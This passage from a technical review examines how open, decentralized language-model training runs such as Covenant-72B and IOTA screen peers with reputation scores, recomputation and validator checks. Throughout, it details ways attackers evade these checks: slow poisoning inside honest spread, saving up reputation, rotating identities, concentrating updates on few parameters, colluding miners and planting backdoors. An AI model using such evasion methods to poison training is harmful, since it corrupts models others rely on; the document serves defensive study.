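The counts don't have to be whole numbers. Jøsang and Ismail let a partly satisfactory transaction add to both counts and give valuable transactions more weight, so a validator could give a round of 500 steps more weight than one of 30. Validators can pool their evidence by adding up their counts, but this assumes that their observations are independent. Two validators that test the same update on the same data would count the same evidence twice.

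Because a peer's behaviour can change, the system can also give older observations less weight. Before each new round, the validator multiplies both counts by a factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. With $\lambda = 0.9$, the counts never add up to more than 10, and the reputation of a peer that never fails levels off at 0.92.

A moving average is simpler:

$$m_t = (1-\alpha)\,m_{t-1} + \alpha\,x_t$$

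where $x_t$ is 1 for a good round and 0 for a bad one. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and a start at 0.5, three good rounds give 0.64 and 20 give 0.94. Each new round has the same weight in a moving average, however much the validator already knows. In the Beta score without forgetting, the first round has a weight of one third and the 21st a weight of 1/23. The Beta score therefore learns faster about newcomers and reacts more slowly to a change in an old peer. With forgetting, it ends up behaving like a moving average.

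OpenSkill, an open-source rating system for multiplayer games, stores an estimate of skill $\mu$ and an uncertainty $\sigma$ for each player. It needs only a ranking, such as the order of the peers' trial losses in one round. That suits training, where typical improvements shrink as the model gets better. With its usual settings, a newcomer starts at $\mu = 25$ and $\sigma = 8.33$, and the system ranks players by $\mu - 3\sigma$, which is zero for a newcomer. After a match between two newcomers, the winner's $\mu$ rises to 27.6, the loser's falls to 22.4, and $\sigma$ falls to 8.07 for both. Their ranking scores are then 3.4 and -1.8.

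One comparison barely reduces the uncertainty about a peer, so a newcomer needs many good results to reach a high ranking score. Rankings are also relative, so one peer comes last in every round even if all of them are honest, and a mediocre attacker ranks well among worse ones.

### Quick exclusion against false accusation

The prior, the forgetting factor and the exclusion threshold together determine how long an attacker stays in the network. The table uses the Beta score and assumes that the validator detects every bad round.

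| Prior | $\lambda$ | Excluded below | Bad rounds in a row that exclude a newcomer | Bad rounds in a row that exclude a peer with 50 good rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 good, 1 bad | 1 (no forgetting) | 0.5 | 1 | 51 |
| 1 good, 1 bad | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 | 7 |
| 8 good, 2 bad | 0.9 | 0.5 | 9 | 16 |
| 1 good, 1 bad | 0.9 | 0.7 | must first earn admission with 2 good rounds | 3 |

Suppose an honest peer fails the validator's test in one round out of ten, for example because it trained on unusual text. With the settings in the last row, an established peer like this spends about one round in 40 below the threshold, so the validator would probably exclude it within a few hundred rounds. With a threshold of 0.5, it falls that low in roughly one round in 100,000. But the settings in the second row exclude a newcomer after a single bad round in its first two, which would happen to about one honest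 newcomer in five. The more generous prior in the third row nearly removes this problem, but it gives every malicious newcomer nine rounds to do harm.

Slow poisoning breaks the assumption that the validator recognises bad rounds. Suppose an attacker shifts its update by half a standard deviation of honest updates each round, and the validator marks a round as bad if the update deviates by more than three standard deviations in the suspicious direction. Honest peers then fail 0.135% of rounds and the attacker fails 0.62%. In 128 rounds, the attacker will probably fail at most once, and one failure leaves its score at 0.98.

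The score fails here because the validator reduces each deviation to a pass or a fail. A stricter threshold keeps more of the information. If a round counts as bad whenever its deviation is above the honest median, honest peers fail half of their rounds and this attacker fails 69%. A fixed-length test with 1% error rates then needs about 137 rounds to separate them, compared with 87 if it uses the deviations themselves. The sequential tests in the previous section are faster still, so a validator with few rounds should give its reputation system the measured deviations.

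### Saving up a good name, and taking turns

Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, earned by praising each other and making honest sales first. An attacker in a training run can also build up a good reputation before cheating. If the system doesn't discount old observations, a peer that works honestly for the first 64 rounds of a 128-round run and sends a bad update in every later round keeps a reputation score of at least 0.5 throughout.

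Forgetting limits this attack to a few rounds but permits another, in which a peer mixes bad rounds with good ones. With $\lambda = 0.9$ and a threshold of 0.5, a peer that alternates between one bad round and two good ones sees its score drop only to 0.61, so it can continue for the whole run. With a threshold of 0.7, it has to work honestly in four rounds out of five.

An attacker with several identities can have them take turns pushing the model. If five identities take turns, each pushing by one honest spread every fifth round, the model receives the same push each round as it would from one identity pushing every round. But each identity's average push is only 0.2 spreads, so Wald's test would need about 225 rounds to identify it, compared with nine for the single identity.

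If the set of malicious peers can change in every round, peers' records become worthless, and Karimireddy and colleagues' lower bound on the loss applies even to aggregation rules that use data from past rounds. An honest peer that sends an extreme value in one round out of ten then has the same record as a malicious peer that attacks in one round out of ten.

Dorfman, Yehya and Levy (2024), in *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning*, studied how much switching a run can survive. Memory itself becomes a weakness when peers switch, because a running average still contains what the peer sent while it was malicious. Their method, DynaBRO, replaces memory across rounds with extra gradients within a round. The server draws a random number $J$, which is usually small, and each peer computes $2^J$ gradients from the same model. The server applies a robust rule to the peers' averages over 1, $2^{J-1}$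 and $2^J$ gradients, which gives three results, and combines them into

$$g = \hat g^{0} + 2^{J}\left(\hat g^{J} - \hat g^{J-1}\right)$$

On average, DynaBRO's gradient estimate has as little bias as one from a very large batch, but the expected computation per round grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds $T$. DynaBRO drops the estimate's correction term if it is implausibly large. The convergence guarantee holds however often peers switch between honest and malicious behavior, provided they switch only between rounds. If they switch between the gradients of a single round, DynaBRO tolerates on the order of $\sqrt{T}$ such rounds without converging more slowly, up to constants and logarithmic factors. For 128 rounds, $\sqrt{T}$ is about 11.

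In an experiment on MNIST digits, eight of 17 peers sent reversed gradients, and a new random set of eight took over every $K$ rounds. Worker momentum with $\beta = 0.99$ failed at $K = 100$, while $\beta = 0.9$ still worked well at $K = 20$. This fits the number of rounds each averages over, which is about 100 for $\beta = 0.99$ and ten for $\beta = 0.9$. DynaBRO's accuracy was stable at every $K$. In a test on CIFAR-10 with 25 peers, momentum with $\beta = 0.9$ did slightly better than DynaBRO when attacks were only brief and rare, but much worse when attacks were longer or more frequent and malicious peers were sometimes in the majority.

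The benefit of extra gradients doesn't carry over directly to training where peers synchronize rarely, because a DiLoCo peer takes its $H$ steps from $H$ different points and its update isn't an average of gradients from one model. The conflict over memory still applies. A validator needs about 36 rounds of records to identify a push of half a spread, but an attacker that changes identity every 20 rounds never leaves that many under one identity.

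### The price of a new name

Changing names also erases a bad record. If newcomers start at 0.5, a peer whose score has fallen to 0.2 gains by leaving and registering again, so scores below the starting value do not deter misbehavior. One remedy is to start newcomers at the lowest score. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) argued that cooperation can survive where names are free if newcomers, including honest ones, accept poor treatment until they have built a record of cooperation. They also proved that, under their assumptions, no other arrangement does significantly better.

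*Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2021) describes a training protocol that puts new peers on probation. A newcomer computes gradients like everyone else, but its gradients are not used to update the model. It publishes a hash of each gradient, a short fingerprint that changes completely if any number changes. Randomly chosen peers recompute some of the gradients and compare the hashes. The newcomer becomes trusted after passing a set number of checks, and is banned if a single hash is missing or wrong.

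Requiring a new identity to pass a probation period ties an attacker's influence to its hardware. Suppose one machine divides its time equally between two identities, each of which must pass five checks to be trusted. Each identity does half the work, so it has a one in two chance of passing each check and a one in 32 chance of passing all five. The attacker can therefore expect about 0.06 trusted identities, compared with one if the machine works honestly for a single identity. Gorbunov and colleagues acknowledge that an expelled attacker can always return after another probation. They also note that malicious peers can approve one another without doing the work, which frees some computation for more identities.

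They suggest that probation should last longer than the model needs to recover from an attack. In their experiments, a probation of 10% of the training time was more than three times the worst recovery time, and 1% was enough when only about a fifth of the peers were malicious. In a DiLoCo run of 128 rounds, 10% is 13 rounds. In Covenant-72B it would be about 620 rounds, so each newcomer's work would go unused for more than eight days.

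A system can charge a registration fee for each new identity instead of requiring wasted work. An attacker that pushes by one spread and lasts nine rounds on average would need about 14 identities to keep pushing for 128 rounds, so it would pay the fee about 14 times. Fees also keep out honest peers who can't afford them.

Stake is a deposit that a peer loses if it is caught cheating. If the validator can prove cheating in a given round with probability $c$, and cheating earns the peer $g$ per round, the peer loses money on average when its stake is larger than $g/c$. At $c = 0.1$, the stake must exceed ten rounds of gains. This deters peers who cheat for payment, but a saboteur may be willing to lose the stake to do damage. A validator should confiscate a stake only on strong evidence, because an honest peer can get a low reputation score through bad luck.

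A run can permanently exclude a peer only if it verifies identities. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) showed that without a central authority, one party can always pose as many, except under unrealistic assumptions about the participants' resources and coordination. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* calls trusted certification the only approach that could eliminate the attack completely. The authority must give each person exactly one identity, which in practice requires manual checks, and must find and revoke stolen identities. INTELLECT-1's list of approved contributors was a simple version of this. A run open to anonymous peers can only make new identities harder to obtain.

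### Recomputing a random sample of rounds

All the scores so far add up weak evidence. Recomputation provides strong evidence from a single round. If the organizers assign each peer its data, the validator can start from the same shared model, repeat the peer's $H$ steps and compare the result with what the peer sent. If it recomputes a random fraction $v$ of a peer's rounds, and the peer cheats in $n$ of them, the validator catches it with probability

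$$1-(1-v)^n$$

With $v = 10\%$ and $n = 22$, this is 90%. The formula doesn't depend on the size of the push, so a push of a quarter of an honest spread, which Wald's test needs about 144 rounds to identify, is as easy to catch as a push of ten spreads. The table shows what different fractions would require in a run with 17 peers.

| Share of rounds recomputed | Cheating rounds for a 90% chance of detection | Chance of catching a peer that cheats in only 5 rounds | Extra work, in peers |
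|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 230 | 5% | 0.2 |
| 5% | 45 | 23% | 0.9 |
| 10% | 22 | 41% | 1.7 |
| 20% | 11 | 67% | 3.4 |
| 50% | 4 | 97% | 8.5 |

At 10%, this check takes more computation than a trusted reference update, which takes the work of one peer. It is weakest against a peer that cheats only a few times. But to do much damage in a few rounds, that peer usually has to send more extreme updates, which the tests of size and direction are more likely to detect.

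Synchronizing less often lets an attacker hide more malicious drift before recomputation catches it. If each round has a 10% chance of being recomputed, a peer that cheats in every round lasts ten rounds on average, whatever $H$ is. In the simple model from earlier, it can hide about 22 times as much drift in ten rounds at $H = 500$ as at $H = 1$.

A validator could reduce this advantage by checking slices of rounds. If a peer publishes a hash of its state after every 50 steps, the validator can pick one of the ten slices in every round and recompute only that. This takes as much compute as recomputing 10% of whole rounds. A peer that cheats in every slice gets caught in the first round it cheats, but one that cheats in a single slice per round lasts ten rounds on average. The peer would have to keep its states until the validator has chosen a slice. For a model with 72 billion parameters,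 one state with AdamW's two running averages takes up about 860 gigabytes at four bytes per value.

### Random validators in practice

In the protocol of Gorbunov and colleagues, after each step the peers jointly generate random numbers that nobody can predict or influence, and use them to choose $m$ peers as validators for the next step. Each validator recomputes another peer's last gradient instead of computing its own. If the hash of its result differs from the peer's hash, the validator accuses that peer. All the other peers then repeat the calculation and ban the accused peer if the accusation is correct or the accuser if it is false.

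The bad gradient has already entered the model by then, so the protocol limits the damage with centered clipping, the rule from the previous section that bounds how far each peer can pull the average. If a fraction $\delta$ of the $n$ peers is malicious, an honest validator checks a given cheater with probability of about $m(1-\delta)/n$ per step.

In the main test, 16 peers trained an image network on CIFAR-10, and seven of them turned malicious after 1,000 honest steps. With one validator per step, the formula gives a 3.5% chance of catching each attacker per step, so catching one takes 28 steps on average. The peers usually expelled all seven within 150 steps. One validator was enough for the model to recover from every attack except the one that keeps malicious updates within the spread of honest ones. That attack required two validators, which used an eighth of all the computation. Attackers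 that cheated in one step out of ten lasted about ten times longer but did less damage at any one time.

Gorbunov and colleagues also trained ALBERT-large, a small language model, on Wikipedia text. With four validators and 31 of 64 peers malicious, the peers banned all the attackers within 100 to 150 steps, and the loss returned to its original curve after about 150 steps. The researchers did not test this model against the attack that hides inside the honest spread.

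The results assume that all the training data is public, that fewer than half of the peers are malicious, and that the malicious set stays the same. The peers in these experiments exchanged gradients at every step. If a DiLoCo run needed as many rounds to expel every malicious peer as these runs needed steps, its 128 rounds could end before it had expelled them all.

### Verification and natural forgetting

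A backdoor may also fade by itself as honest peers keep training. Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training*, combine this effect, which they call absorption, with random checks. A central owner gives each training step to one randomly chosen trainer. Installing the backdoor takes $\tau$ malicious steps, and it stops working after $\pi + 1$ honest steps in a row. If a share $p$ of the steps goes to malicious trainers and $q = 1-p$ to honest ones, an installed backdoor survives for an average of

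$$\mu_A = \frac{1-q^{\pi+1}}{p\,q^{\pi+1}}$$

steps. In their experiments, $\tau$ was 2 and $\pi$ was 27. With only 10% malicious trainers, $\mu_A$ is then 181 steps, while reinstalling the backdoor takes between 10 and 100 steps, depending on whether honest steps undo partial progress. According to the model, the backdoor would therefore be active between 64% and 95% of the time. Absorption alone is a poor defence if attackers keep coming back.

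So the owner also verifies 10% of the steps. Seddik and colleagues assumed that a check detects a malicious step 90% of the time. When the owner catches a trainer, it cuts that trainer's weight by 20%, which lowers the trainer's chance of getting further steps. They tested this on an image network with 100 trainers, half of them malicious, over 10,000 steps. The backdoor worked on 99.5% of triggered images with absorption alone and on 7.2% when verification was added. Ordinary accuracy stayed at about 80%, and verification added 2.8% to the running time.

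In a run with few rounds, this penalty would be too mild. A DiLoCo peer that cheats in every round of a 128-round run would still have about a quarter of its weight halfway through. A failed recomputation is much stronger evidence than a bad score, so immediate exclusion makes more sense, as long as honest peers can reliably pass the check.

Seddik and colleagues also assume that attackers don't know when training will end, but acknowledge that one who did could poison the last steps before deployment. Open runs often announce a token budget, so peers can estimate the end. A validator could recompute all of the final rounds or finish training on trusted machines. A backdoor installed in two steps is probably also shallower than one built up over many rounds. Seddik and colleagues suggest that their approach could extend to a recent variant of DiLoCo, but they did not test it. DiLoCo averages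 the attacker's update with honest ones in each round, instead of alternating between them as the Markov chain does.

### What makes recomputation hard

To repeat a DiLoCo round, the validator also needs the peer's AdamW state and, with SparseLoCo, its error-feedback buffer. The peer must provide both and must have published their hashes at the end of the previous round, or it could make up a state that would produce a malicious update. On similar hardware, recomputing a round takes as long as the peer's training, so the validator either delays the exchange or accepts updates before checking them.

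Matching hashes also require the two calculations to agree in every bit. This is hard across different hardware, because the result of adding floating-point numbers depends on the order of the additions, and graphics processors don't always use the same order. These small differences can grow over hundreds of steps. Two honest machines would then produce slightly different updates with completely different hashes.

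The validator can instead accept any update within some distance of its own result. An attacker may then add a shift of that size in every round, much like hiding within the honest spread in the tests described earlier. But the allowed distance should be much smaller than that spread, because the validator and the peer start from the same model and use the same text, which removes the noise from random batches. How much smaller depends on how far two honest machines drift apart over $H$ steps, which the run's operators would have to measure on its hardware before setting the limit. Compression makes the comparison harder, because a tiny difference can change which values are large enough to send. The validator should therefore compare updates before compression, or tolerate mismatches among the smallest values that the peer sent.

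Reputation is useful even when the validator can recompute rounds, because it can guide which ones to check. Recomputing 5% of the rounds of 20 established peers and half of those of two newcomers takes an average of two recomputations per round, slightly fewer than checking every peer at 10%. A newcomer that cheats in five rounds has a 97% chance of being caught. The rate for established peers has to stay well above zero, or an attacker could work honestly until it was no longer checked and then start to cheat.

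## How have open training runs screened their peers, and what did they observe?

Two language-model runs that anyone could join produced models about as good as comparable ones from data centres. Both screened their peers with a system called Gauntlet, which tests a few randomly chosen peers in each round and drops those that do poor work. Nobody planted attackers in either run, so the results show little about how much slow poisoning Gauntlet would catch. Gauntlet's testing schedule also relies on thousands of rounds. In a run of 128 rounds with as many registered peers as the first run allowed, a validator would test each peer only two or three times.

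### How Gauntlet scores a peer

Lidin and colleagues built Gauntlet for the 1.2-billion-parameter run on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in its own tokens. The system accepts peers' updates only during a short window at the end of each round. The validator runs a compute-heavy test on a few peers and lighter checks on many more.

The expensive test measures trial loss. If $\theta$ is the shared model, $\Delta_p$ the update from peer $p$ and $L(\theta, D)$ the model's loss on a text sample $D$, the peer's loss score is

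$$\text{LossScore}_p(D) = L(\theta, D) - L\big(\theta - \beta\,\mathrm{sign}(\Delta_p),\, D\big)$$

A helpful update gets a positive score. The sign function keeps only whether each value is positive or negative, so the trial moves every parameter by the same amount $\beta$. Lidin and colleagues set $\beta$ below the run's learning rate because a single peer's update is noisier than an average of many peers' updates, and a full step would more often raise the loss.

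A peer that kept the same strategy could get very different loss scores in two consecutive rounds. The order of peers within one round was more reliable, and peers that processed more text tended to rank higher. The validator therefore draws five peers at random in each round, ranks them by loss score and treats the ranking as the result of a match in OpenSkill, the rating system for games from the previous section. This gives each peer a LossRating that persists between tests.

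A second score, $\mu_p$, tests whether the peer did its own work. Every peer must include a unique piece of text, assigned by the validator, in its training data for the round. The validator measures the loss score on that text and on random other text, and updates

$$\mu_p \leftarrow \gamma\,\mu_p + (1-\gamma)\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\text{LossScore}_p(D_p^{\text{assigned}}) - \text{LossScore}_p(D^{\text{random}})\big)$$

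where $\gamma$ sets how slowly old results fade. An honest peer's update should help most on the text it trained on, so its results are mostly +1. A copied update has no special connection to the copier's assigned text, so its results are +1 and -1 about equally often and $\mu_p$ stays near zero. Each test yields only one bit of evidence. Over hundreds of tests the two cases separate clearly, but after three tests, one copier in eight still has a perfect record.

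The test detects peers that copy or do too little work, but a malicious peer that trains on its assigned text and then adds a small shift still passes.

### The cheap checks

The cheap checks cover a larger group of peers, which always includes those whose updates currently enter the model. The validator checks that each peer uploaded something, on time and in the right format. It also checks whether the peer still has the same model as everyone else. For this, peers upload two parameter values from each tensor (a block of the model's parameters), and the validator computes

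$$\text{SyncScore} = \frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|\theta_i^{\text{validator}} - \theta_i^{\text{peer}}\right|$$

over the $N$ uploaded values. The final update also keeps only signs, so each round moves every parameter by exactly the learning rate $\alpha$, and the score gives a rough count of the updates that a peer has missed. The limit is 3.

The count is very rough, because a parameter that moves up and then down ends where it started. If the signs were random, a peer could miss about 14 updates before its average score exceeded 3. The validator also relies on values the peer reports, and a malicious peer with a correct copy of the model can report the right values whatever it trained on. The check therefore finds faulty peers much more easily than dishonest ones.

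Each failed check multiplies $\mu_p$ by 0.75, so five failures reduce it to 24% of its original value and ten to 6%. If $\mu_p$ is negative, the penalty moves it towards zero and improves the peer's standing. Implementations therefore have to handle negative values separately.

### From scores to pay and influence

A peer's overall score is the product of the two numbers, $P_p = \mu_p \times \text{LossRating}_p$. Its share of the pay is

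$$x_p = \frac{(P_p - P_{\min})^2}{\sum_k (P_k - P_{\min})^2}$$

where $P_{\min}$ is the lowest score. The square discourages people from registering many weak peers. Suppose one identity with all of a person's machines would score 4 above the minimum, while two identities with half the machines each would score 2 above it. One identity earns in proportion to 16, and two earn in proportion to 8.

Influence is assigned differently, with the 15 highest-scoring peers each getting a weight of 1/15 in the average and all others getting none. A peer that barely qualifies therefore affects the model as much as the best one. This means a saboteur who doesn't care about pay gains influence by splitting its machines among several identities, if more than one of them reaches the top 15.

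Before averaging, the system scales all messages to equal length. It then takes the sign of the average, so no parameter can move by more than one learning rate in a round. Lidin and colleagues report that the scaling "significantly reduced the impact of byzantine peers", which implies that some peers did send bad updates. The paper gives no numbers, and some of these updates may have been accidents. Lidin and colleagues also report that the scaling did not slow training in simulations with only cooperative peers.

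Even when all messages have the same length, an attacker can dominate part of the model by putting nearly all of its message's length into, for example, 1% of the model. Its values there would be ten times as large as an honest peer's. If the 14 honest updates have little in common, their sum is only about 3.7 times as long as one of them, so the attacker would decide nearly nine out of ten signs in that part. The trial can't detect this because it keeps only the signs of the peer's own update, and the attacker can send honest signs for the other 99%. This estimate assumes that the system scales each message as a whole and that the values roughly follow a normal distribution. Scaling each layer separately would make the attack harder.

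Lidin and colleagues also acknowledge the risk of malicious behaviour that the scores don't detect, such as slow poisoning. Giving updates equal lengths and using only signs limits the damage from a single oversized update like the one described earlier, but not from slow poisoning.

Gauntlet also depends on a single validator. Bittensor has several validators, each of which puts up a stake, but for simplicity only the one with the largest stake supplied the list of the top 15 peers and the copies of the model that newcomers start from. Bias or a fault in that validator would affect the whole run.

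### What the first open run showed

Lidin and colleagues compared the 1.2-billion-parameter model with one they trained with AdamW on the same collection of web text, using 15 peers, none of them anonymous. The scores are percentages on three tests of common sense and simple science.

| Test | Open run | AdamW comparison |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 51.0 | 51.0 |
| PIQA | 71.4 | 71.9 |
| ARC-Easy | 59.2 | 58.9 |

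This comparison is the closest these runs came to a controlled test of open participation. But the organizers could only estimate how much text the peers processed, at 100 to 200 billion tokens, compared with 120 billion for AdamW. If the peers used much more text, the extra training could have made up for some harm.

Lidin and colleagues also simulated three peers to test the LossRating. One processed the standard 400,000 tokens per round, another processed 800,000, and the third paused early on for three rounds and then continued from its outdated model. The peer with more data was rated clearly ahead, and the delayed peer soon fell behind. The simulation shows the rating detects poor or outdated work, but none of the peers tried to look honest while doing harm.

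Such comparisons only work if peers' models match. In an earlier version, the team let the models of peers and validators drift apart somewhat, which made it hard to tell whether a bad loss score came from the peer's work or from the difference between models. DiLoCo avoids this problem because its peers start every round from the same model.

### How often each peer gets a test

Templar, the team behind the run, lists a maximum of 250 registered peers in its model card. With that many peers and five tests per round, each peer would be tested once every 50 rounds on average. That is 400 tests over 20,000 rounds, but only two or three over 128 rounds, and about 8% of peers would get none in those 128 rounds. If fewer peers are active, each gets more tests.

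For each schedule, the last column of the table gives the smallest shift in a peer's trial loss that Wald's test would detect, on average, before the run ends, if both error rates are 1%. The shift is measured in units of the spread of honest peers' scores. A rating based on rankings needs more tests because it discards the size of the differences.

| Schedule | Rounds | Active peers | Tests per peer | Smallest shift |
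|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five tests per round, as in the 1.2-billion run | 20,000 | 250 | 400 | 0.15 |
| Five tests per round | 128 | 250 | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| Five tests per round | 128 | 24 | 27 | 0.58 |
| Every peer, every round | 128 | 24 | 128 | 0.27 |

A peer that turns malicious after earning a high rating benefits most from rare tests. The checks that take little compute cover the top 15 peers continually, but the trial-loss test draws its peers at random. With 250 peers, such an attacker waits 50 rounds on average for its next test, and it may not be removed after a single bad result. Those 50 rounds are 50 training steps at $H = 1$ and 25,000 in a DiLoCo run with $H = 500$.

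Long rounds also make it practical to test every peer. The validator computes four losses per peer, one before and one after the update on each of the two texts. Each loss takes about a third of the work of a training step, so testing 24 peers takes as much work as 32 steps on batches of the same size. That is about a whole round at $H = 30$ but only 6% of one at $H = 500$, and smaller batches reduce it. A validator with few rounds should therefore test every peer in every round.

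### Covenant-72B

Gauntlet also screened the peers of Covenant-72B, which Lidin and colleagues described in March 2026. After each 20-minute training window, peers spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates. SparseLoCo doesn't reduce the average to signs, so the system scaled each update to the median length to limit large ones.

On average, 24.4 peers sent updates in each round, and 16.9 of them had their updates averaged into the model. Over about 6,200 rounds, the run left out roughly 46,000 of 151,000 updates, or 31%. The organizers deliberately kept more peers active than the model used, so that a replacement was always ready, and they averaged the updates of at most 20 peers per round. This cap probably explains only some of the exclusions, since the average round used about three fewer updates than the cap allowed. The checks must have removed many of the others. Lidin and colleagues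 mention failed checks, poor updates and suspected copying but don't give separate counts, so the 31% can't be used to estimate how many peers were malicious.

Some excluded peers were probably honest. *Checkpoint-One*, an early progress report from Covenant AI, the company behind the run, describes a validator that became unstable, for example by running out of memory, and caused peers to lose synchronization with the shared model. A validator can therefore penalize a peer for a fault that the validator caused. Other peers sent their updates at the wrong time. The team changed the reward system to reduce these problems.

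The earlier figure of at least 70 contributors is a count of registration numbers, which can change hands, so there may have been more contributors. If the validator again tested five peers per round, it ran about 31,000 tests in total, an average of at most about 440 per contributor.

The hardware requirement also made false identities more expensive. A peer needed at least eight B200 GPUs, a type of data-centre chip, to be competitive. An attacker who wanted five of the 17 places would have needed about 40 GPUs, unless they found a way to pass the assigned-data test without doing the work.

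### Why honest peers differ in these runs

Gauntlet rewards peers for improving on the standard training program. Lidin and colleagues want participants to optimize their hardware, network connections and code, and they suspect that some tuned their settings to lower the loss quickly. According to Learn Bittensor, peers that run only the default program lose their registration. Covenant AI reports that when peers became faster, it shortened the time window, partly to make its token count estimates more reliable.

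This competition probably creates the lasting differences between honest peers that help a slow attacker most. It also rules out strict recomputation, which can catch a malicious push of any size, because the validator would have to know exactly which steps a peer took. Gauntlet deliberately lets peers choose their steps and checks only whether the result helps the model.

### What good benchmark scores can show

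The table compares Covenant-72B with two models of similar size trained in data centres. The scores are percentages on ARC-Challenge (science questions), HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) and MMLU (exam questions in many subjects).

| Model | Training text | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 1.1 trillion tokens | 56.8 | 80.6 | 67.1 |
| LLM360 K2 (65B) | 1.4 trillion tokens | 53.8 | 82.9 | 65.5 |
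| LLaMA-2-70B | 2 trillion tokens | 57.4 | 84.3 | 65.6 |

Clark (2026), in his newsletter *ImportAI 449*, calls Covenant-72B a standard model that would have pleased people in 2023 or 2024. Its scores rule out an attack that wrecked the model, but they can't show whether Gauntlet stopped attackers, because they would be the same if no one had attacked.

They also can't rule out a small loss of quality. Covenant-72B scored 2.3 points lower than K2 on HellaSwag. Lidin and colleagues attribute such gaps mainly to differences in data and training recipes. That is plausible, but a weak saboteur could produce the same gap. Ordinary training choices move these scores by similar amounts. When the organizers switched to higher-quality text for the last 90 rounds, MMLU rose from 62.5 to 67.1 and HellaSwag fell by 0.8 points.

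After 110,000 inner steps of the run, the loss and several other measures stopped improving. The organizers lowered the outer learning rate from 1 to 0.65, which helped. Ordinary noise is a likely explanation for the plateau, but a steady push from malicious peers could also cause one. Lowering the outer learning rate would weaken that push too, so the improvement doesn't show which of the two was responsible.

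A backdoor wouldn't appear in these scores. The organizers later fine-tuned the model on 14.8 billion tokens, outside the open run, but didn't test whether this would remove a backdoor.

Planting malicious machines in a run would show how well its screening works, because the researchers would know which machines it should find. *SENTINEL* (2026) uses this method to test a defence for pipeline-parallel training, in which each machine holds only some of the model's layers and passes its results to the next. It reports F1 scores above 90% in training with hundreds of machines. The attacks corrupt the values that pass between layers, so the result doesn't carry over to a validator that checks pseudo-gradients.

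The organizers of an open run could do something similar by secretly registering a few peers that add a known push. If the validator caught all 20 of 20 such peers, the organizers could be 95% confident that it catches at least 86% of attackers who behave the same way. The planted peers would have to do real work to keep their places, and the organizers would have to remove the pushes from the model.

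### Runs that admitted only approved peers

Only approved participants could join the training runs for INTELLECT-1 and for Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model that the Psyche project trained with DeMo. Approval makes false identities much harder to obtain, so records from earlier rounds remain useful, which matters most when there are few rounds.

Approving participants doesn't verify the updates they send. An approved participant can still turn malicious, and someone can break into an honest participant's machine. Either would have been hard to notice in INTELLECT-1, because its averaging method never let anyone see the separate updates.

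Both models scored below Covenant-72B on every benchmark that Lidin and colleagues report, with 32.7 and 24.2 on MMLU. This isn't evidence for open admission, because both models were smaller and used different data and training methods. Requiring approval turns some participants away, but the difference in participation between these runs was modest. INTELLECT-1 had up to 14 participants at once, while Covenant-72B averaged 16.9. Covenant-72B's hardware requirement may have limited participation as much as an approval list would have.

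### IOTA: repeating the work of random participants

IOTA, another project on Bittensor, takes the opposite approach to Gauntlet. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib et al., 2025) describes a pipeline-parallel design in which each participant, called a miner, trains one part of the model. Miners take several local steps before combining their work, as in DiLoCo. A validator monitors a randomly chosen miner without the miner knowing, repeats part of its training and compares the results by cosine similarity.

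The comparison works only if every miner follows the prescribed training exactly, so Quinque and colleagues do not let miners improve the algorithm. A miner earns a fixed amount for each piece of work, so it gains nothing from a cleverer method. The comparison tolerates small differences, so an attacker could deviate slightly without being detected.

Scores expire after a set time. If a score lasts for a time $\gamma$ and the miners fully synchronize every $T_s$, a miner holds about

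$$N_{\text{scores}} = \frac{\gamma}{T_s}$$

scores at once. With few scores, a miner's pay fluctuates. With a long lifetime, bad miners stay in the network for longer. Simulations by Quinque and colleagues suggest that miners have to synchronize several times an hour to keep $\gamma$ below ten hours. At Covenant-72B's pace of one round in about 20 minutes, a ten-hour lifetime allows 30 scores. With $H = 500$ at the same speed, a round takes 5.6 hours and a miner would hold fewer than two.

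IOTA also checks the averaging. The system divides the model's weights into as many pieces as there are pairs of miners, and both members of a pair average the same piece. If their results disagree, one of them has made a mistake or cheated. Quinque and colleagues illustrate this with 50 miners, ten of them deceptive, who stand out because they disagree with almost everyone. Miners know only their own pieces, which is meant to prevent them from finding their partners. But someone who runs ten of the 50 miners could compare the pieces assigned to each and find the 45 pairs, out of 1,225, in which both miners are theirs. Those pairs could agree on false values for about 4% of the weights.

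A third check, CLASP, was not ready for the first release. It sends each batch of text along a random path through the miners and compares the average loss of the batches each miner handled. Quinque and colleagues tested it on a toy model with five layers of five miners, where normal batches had a loss of 4.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2. They assumed that a malicious miner raises the loss by 10%, which is easy to spot because it is over two standard deviations. If an attacker raised the loss by only 0.01, it would take about 3,600 of that miner's batches to detect the difference at three standard deviations, and a backdoor might not raise the loss at all. The results are preliminary, and the primer predates the public launch planned for June 2025.

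### Reported cheating, and the networks since March 2026

The known reports of cheating are more about peers seeking pay than sabotaging the model. Learn Bittensor describes peers that copy and peers that fit their updates too closely to their own data. According to the guide, validators penalize both, but it doesn't document particular cases. The papers on the two Gauntlet runs don't identify any peer as a saboteur. This is weak evidence that no one tried, because a successful slow attack would leave no obvious sign.

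Templar's organizers expected people to exploit the rewards. According to *Why is Templar (SN3) Currently Burning 95% to 100% of Miner Emissions?* on TAO Daily, a site that covers Bittensor, Templar withheld half of the peers' possible rewards during the 72-billion-parameter run. Afterwards it held a contest for optimization work that paid only the winner. It withheld 95% of the rewards, and all of them if it detected gaming.

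The network behind Covenant-72B broke up soon after the run. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Covenant AI announced on 9 April 2026 that it was leaving Bittensor. Its founder, Sam Dare, accused the Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves of controlling the network alone and of stopping payments to Covenant's projects. Steeves, who also co-authored the Gauntlet paper, responded indirectly and did not address the accusations. Dare said the company would continue working on decentralized training elsewhere.

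If the accusations are accurate, one person could stop payments to an open run and damage it without sending a bad update. Gauntlet depends on those payments to attract honest peers, and if honest peers leave, malicious peers make up a larger share of those who remain.

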